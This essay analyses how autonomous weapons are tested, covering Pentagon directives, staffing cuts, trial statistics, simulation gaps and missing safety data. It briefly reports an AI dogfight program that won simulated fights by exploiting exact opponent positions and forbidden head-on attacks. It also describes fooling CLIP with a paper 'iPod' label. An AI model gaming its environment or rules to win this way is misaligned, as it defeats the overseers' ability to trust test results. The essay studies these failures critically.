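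This is a large improvement, and it is directly relevant to new viewing angles. CLIP probably did better partly because its 400 million training pictures include many odd angles, so less was unfamiliar to it. It still did badly where its training data were thin. It read only 88 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, while much simpler programs exceed 99 per cent. Researchers also got it to label an apple as an iPod by sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on the apple.

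A European defence consortium tested the claim on military images in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). It ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The images had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. Within each family, larger models generally did better. The best model came close to 30 per cent, out of a possible 100, in average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

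The task was also easier than the one a weapon would face. The team merged tanks, lorries and cars into one class, so a detector that labelled a family car a "vehicle" was counted as correct. But many of the objects were small or half hidden, which would make the task harder for any detector.

Broader training data helped only when it resembled the task. After extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities, the detectors got better at finding objects in images taken from the air and worse at finding them in images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, but they used their military images only for testing, so they did not measure how much training on such images would help.

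Military data are hard to collect. Car companies can film pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but few people can photograph a rival's missile launchers up close. Developers fill the gap with artificial images, which differ from real ones. *SAMPLE*, a radar collection described in *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025), pairs simulated and measured images of ten types of military vehicle. The two kinds of image differ enough that researchers use the difference to test models in unfamiliar conditions. Even varied training data can lose their benefit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if engineers keep adjusting a model until it works in the one region where they check it, it may get worse in other regions that its training covered.

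Larger models also need more computing power than a small munition can carry, though this limit is loosening as chips improve. A harder problem is that a model can recognise known objects well but flag unknown ones poorly. In the radar study, a classifier trained without cargo ships distinguished tankers from fishing vessels with 93 per cent balanced accuracy, an average that counts both types equally, but the best novelty score for cargo ships was only 63 per cent. Larger models will probably make fewer mistakes, but neither study shows whether the newest general-purpose models will have low confidence when they do make them.

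### Research on open-world novelty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, addressed that question in a programme called SAIL-ON, announced in 2019. Its evaluators had AI programs play games, including Monopoly and a version of Angry Birds, and changed the rules or the physics at an unannounced moment. A program had to detect the change without raising too many false alarms and then recover its performance.

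One of the resulting programs, HYDRA, continually compared outcomes with the predictions of its internal model. If its shots kept landing in the wrong place, it could revise an assumption, such as the strength of gravity, and plan again. Shiwali Mohan and colleagues reported in 2023 that it could detect and adapt to some kinds of novelty in three game-like settings. Comparing predictions with outcomes is a promising way to catch unfamiliar behaviour because it can work even when no single picture looks strange.

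In a game, however, a program could lose several rounds while it worked out what had changed, whereas a single-use munition has only one attempt. Checking predictions against outcomes therefore suits steering better than attacking. A boat that predicts where each fishing vessel will be in ten seconds can check the prediction ten seconds later, often early enough to slow down if it was wrong.

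## What testing can and cannot show

A munition that can be used only once can't be fixed after it fails, so the people who build and buy it have to find its faults before launch. American rules require a lot of testing, but no affordable number of trials can rule out rare failures. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also cut the staff who check test results, while setting tight deadlines for fielding new weapons.

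### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reprints the directive's testing requirements. The main ones are:

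- Engineers must check the hardware and software thoroughly and test the weapon realistically, including for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- They must repeatedly test its resistance to cyberattack.
- If it uses AI, they must confirm that they can rapidly reprogram it with new data.
- After the first operational tests, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions, they must test any later change to make sure that it has not weakened a critical safety feature.
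- The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

None of these requirements includes a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials. In its public summary of the directive, the Department of Defense asks for "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions. Some flexibility makes sense because a missile interceptor and a patrol boat need different tests, but it also lets hurried reviewers accept weak evidence.

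The requirements on reprogramming and retesting are hard to satisfy together. An army that retrains its target classifier every week to keep up with enemy camouflage cannot repeat months of trials after each update. The directive calls for automated testing, including simulation, wherever feasible.

A change in how people use a weapon can matter as much as new software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that policy alone keeps some weapons semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Tests with an operator making that decision would not show how often the drone would pick the wrong target on its own.

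The guidebook is advisory. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too vague to test, and that AI components whose workings engineers cannot inspect will perform unpredictably in untested situations. It also notes that 58 states have endorsed a 2023 declaration calling for rigorous testing of military AI, though Russia, China and Iran have not. Australia described its controls to the Geneva talks in 2019. They start with design, testing and legal review, continue with operator training and limits on each mission, and end with an evaluation after the action. Like the American directive, the Australian paper gives no numerical pass mark.

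### Fewer testers and tighter deadlines

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation works outside the armed services, approves their test plans and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's budget request to Congress in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

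The division that helps project teams use AI responsibly is also short of people. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. By April the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 measures in its plan for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials whom congressional auditors surveyed said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles. Fewer people are now available to question a weak test report, though this does not prove that anyone has fielded an unsafe weapon.

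On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo meant to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, some of which can pick their targets automatically. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and should complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, which is reasonable because troops without defences can die while they wait. A riskier provision bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Moving a weapon from a desert base to a town beside an airport should count as such a change, but the review can be repeated only if someone recognises that it does.

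Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should start work by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists cover its commander, legal powers and careers in robotics, but not testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force is likely to handle operational testing, training and deployment. An organisation that has to deploy a system by a fixed date will find it hard to fail that system in testing.

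Congress may strengthen the testing requirements. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's reviews into law and have the operational test office check that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". In the summer of 2026, Liang described the bill's chances of final passage as uncertain. The House draft left more to the Pentagon. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard methods for testing national security AI by early October. Those methods may be classified, so outsiders may never be able to judge them.

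### How many trials are enough

The earlier calculation for the Navy's 183 encounters works for any number n of independent trials. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

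95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. For the 183 encounters, the rule gives the same upper limit as before, 1.6 per cent, even if all of them were faultless. Each failure raises the number of trials needed to establish the same limit.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after n trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
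|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

A boat that met ten vessels a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 encounters. Ten boats could do it in ten months. Single-use munitions are harder to test this many times because each full trial destroys one. At an assumed $50,000 apiece, 30,000 trials would cost $1.5 billion. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND research institute applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016 and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers.

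Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by building in separate safeguards. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a safeguard fails in fewer than 1 encounter out of 100. If two such safeguards fail independently, both will fail in fewer than 1 encounter out of 10,000. But safeguards that rely on the same camera, battery or incorrect position data will often fail together, and engineers need further evidence to show that they don't.

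### Related trials, new seas and software updates

The rule of three assumes independent trials, which are rare in practice. If the Navy's 183 encounters took place on 20 voyages, and conditions on each voyage largely determined how the software performed, the record is equivalent to little more than 20 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 14 per cent.

The mix of traffic differs from sea to sea. Suppose the Navy's drone boats completed 30,000 encounters without a collision, but only 300 of those were with boats engaged in fishing. For those boats alone, the bound is 1 collision in 100 encounters. If the Navy then moved its drone boats to a fishing ground where 60 per cent of encounters were with such boats, the record would be compatible with one collision in about 170 encounters. The full record of 30,000 would be reassuring only about the old waters.

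A software update creates a partly different program. Engineers can still use some of the earlier test results if they can show that the change does not affect steering or targeting, but this is hard with a neural network because retraining can alter its response to any input. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, made 21 test flights with AI pilots for DARPA, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical code. The flights tested a series of programs, so they do not count as 21 trials of the same program.

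### What each method misses

Because counting trials is so expensive, engineers combine several methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on a range | How the real hull, sensors and software work together | Traffic and behaviour that the organisers did not arrange |
| Simulation | Performance over millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
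| Automated search for failures | Which situations defeat the software | How often those situations occur |
| Supervised use in real traffic | Problems that nobody thought of | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Monitors in service | When a weapon crosses limits that people set beforehand | Dangers that the monitor's own sensors cannot detect |

Automated search is good at finding weaknesses, as with the two simulated ships that learned to trap a collision-avoidance program. Turning its results into an accident rate also requires knowing how often each situation occurs. If the program collides in half of a certain kind of encounter, and that kind makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters at sea, it adds 1 collision per 200,000 encounters. The frequency of the encounter is usually the doubtful number, because nobody has counted such encounters. Road researchers have better traffic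 data. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulated drivers trained to create dangerous situations could make safety testing of a self-driving car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They corrected for how rare those situations are on real roads.

Supervised use in traffic is the only method in the table that regularly exposes the software to people who are not part of the test. It puts those people at some risk, but tests of target recognition can avoid most of that risk. An army could mount a loitering munition's camera and software on an unarmed drone, fly it over ordinary roads and record what it would have attacked. On the road with 19,900 civilian vehicles described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would show up within the first few hundred vehicles. The result would apply only to similar roads, and no enemy would be trying to fool the software, but the test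 is cheap.

Monitors that run in service work best when the danger is simple. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s in 2014 with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls it upright and makes it climb. It has saved more than ten pilots. Monitoring an armed boat is harder because skiffs move, so a stored map can't show where they are. If the monitor relies on the same radar as the steering software, both will miss any skiff the radar fails to detect.

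### The gap between simulation and reality

A computer can simulate a million encounters at sea overnight. If none ends in a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the collision rate, but that bound applies only to the simulation.

Small simplifications can make a simulated sea much safer than a real one. Suppose a radar picks up a skiff in only half of its sweeps. A simple simulation treats each miss as a separate coin toss, so the chance of missing the skiff ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. At sea, a long swell or an unfavourable angle can hide the skiff for all ten sweeps, and the chance might be 1 in 10. Simulated skippers are also a weak point, because they behave only as a programmer specified or as a model learned from recorded traffic.

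Software can also win in ways that would be unacceptable outside the simulator. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

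Engineers compare a simulation with live tests and correct it where the two differ. Pentagon rules require them to accredit each model for a particular use, so a model checked in calm water needs a new check before anyone relies on it for rough seas. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes how the Navy tests its ships' missile defences on an old remote-controlled destroyer, because some of the firings are too dangerous with a crew aboard. These tests also supply the data for checking the Navy's simulations, but GAO found no clear plan for replacing the ageing ship. Without live data, engineers can keep using a simulation that no longer matches the weapons and threats it represents.

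### The case for physical test ranges

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that simulation alone is not enough to deploy a data-driven AI system successfully. Her main evidence is that two of the most common kinds of self-driving crash appeared only when the cars drove in real traffic. She concludes that states should pay for physical test ranges and agree on specific test protocols, perhaps through the United Nations or NATO, and share the costs with industry. People cannot supervise weapons that act faster than humans can react, so in her view people have to certify the AI beforehand.

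Her case against relying on simulation is strong, but the case for ranges is weaker because the failures she cites appeared on public streets, where nobody had arranged the traffic. A range with three hired boats on planned courses could miss the same kinds of failure. A useful range would need fishing crews working as they normally do, unfamiliar vessels, bad weather and a team that tries to deceive the weapon without telling its makers how.

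Such a range would still be far better than none, because real sensors can be tested there in real water, away from bystanders. The White House memorandum calls for an "AI test range", subject to funding, but mentions it as part of a plan for computing facilities, so that range may be mostly digital.

### Learning by failure

Anduril and Shield AI defend their failed trials as the normal way to improve a product. They have a point, particularly early in development. If a boat's software has ten faults that each cause a failure in 1 encounter out of 100, a test of 300 encounters has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing each fault. Fixing the faults found removes most of the danger.

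Breaking prototypes helps less once the common faults are gone. If the software also has a thousand faults that each cause a failure once in a million encounters, the boat still fails about once in 1,000. Another 300 encounters will probably reveal none of these faults, and repairing one lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. Real software contains such rare faults. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's large programs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Breaking prototypes is therefore a good way to make a very unsafe weapon fairly safe, but it does little to show that the weapon is ready to travel among ferries.

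Critics object mainly to who bears the risk. Sailors in the California trials had warned of possible deaths, and the rower in Baltimore had never agreed to take part in a test. There was also pressure to deliver quickly. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and all three California incidents happened in the four months before that deadline. The timing is consistent with the critics' account, but it does not prove that haste caused any of the incidents.

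Slow testing can also expose crews to risk. GAO reports that trials of new warships often come so late that sailors "first learn the capabilities and limitations" of a ship in training, exercises or its first deployment. Operational testing of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford began in August 2022 and may last into the 2027 budget year. If a drone took that long to test while its enemy changed tactics every month, it would be obsolete before testing ended.

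The makers' defence is convincing when a failure happens on closed ground and among people who accepted the risk, and engineers learn something from it. A crash on an empty range with full recordings meets all three conditions. The Baltimore collision met none of them for the avoidance software, because the test team had switched it off.

Under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon would also learn from failures in combat. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is realistic, but armies mostly count the targets they destroy. Unless someone also counts the civilian vehicles hit, a munition that hits many tanks and a few civilian lorries may look better than a more selective one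 that hits fewer tanks and no lorries.

### What the public record lacks

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the directive's senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon, and they lack the figures needed to judge the weapons.

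| Missing figure | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Hours of use in each control mode | Turning a count of accidents into a rate |
| Near misses | Spotting a danger before it causes a collision |
| Results by weather, place and type of traffic | Checking whether a good average hides a bad result in snow or among fishing boats |
| Errors in combat | Comparing test results with performance against an enemy |

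Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents. If a boat collides once in 10,000 encounters and has 100 near misses for every collision, 3,000 encounters will probably produce no collision but about 30 near misses. Cummings credits shared reports in commercial aviation with helping to solve the problems that cockpit automation caused in the 1990s.

Errors in combat are the hardest to measure. A one-way weapon's video stops at impact, so someone has to reach the wreckage to find out what it hit and who was there. In contested territory that may take months or never happen. An army that checks only the strikes its operators doubted will also miss any errors in the rest.

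Armed forces have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who learns that a weapon's recognition fails in snow will move in snow. That justifies withholding results by condition, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the total hours, interventions and near misses. Auditors with security clearance could examine the withheld results, as GAO did with the Navy's ship tests before it published a version of its report without the sensitive details.

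The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Even if the repository stayed classified, it would help engineers, because one military service could learn from another's accidents. But the public could check the Pentagon's safety claims only if the department released at least the total number of incidents and the hours the systems were in use.
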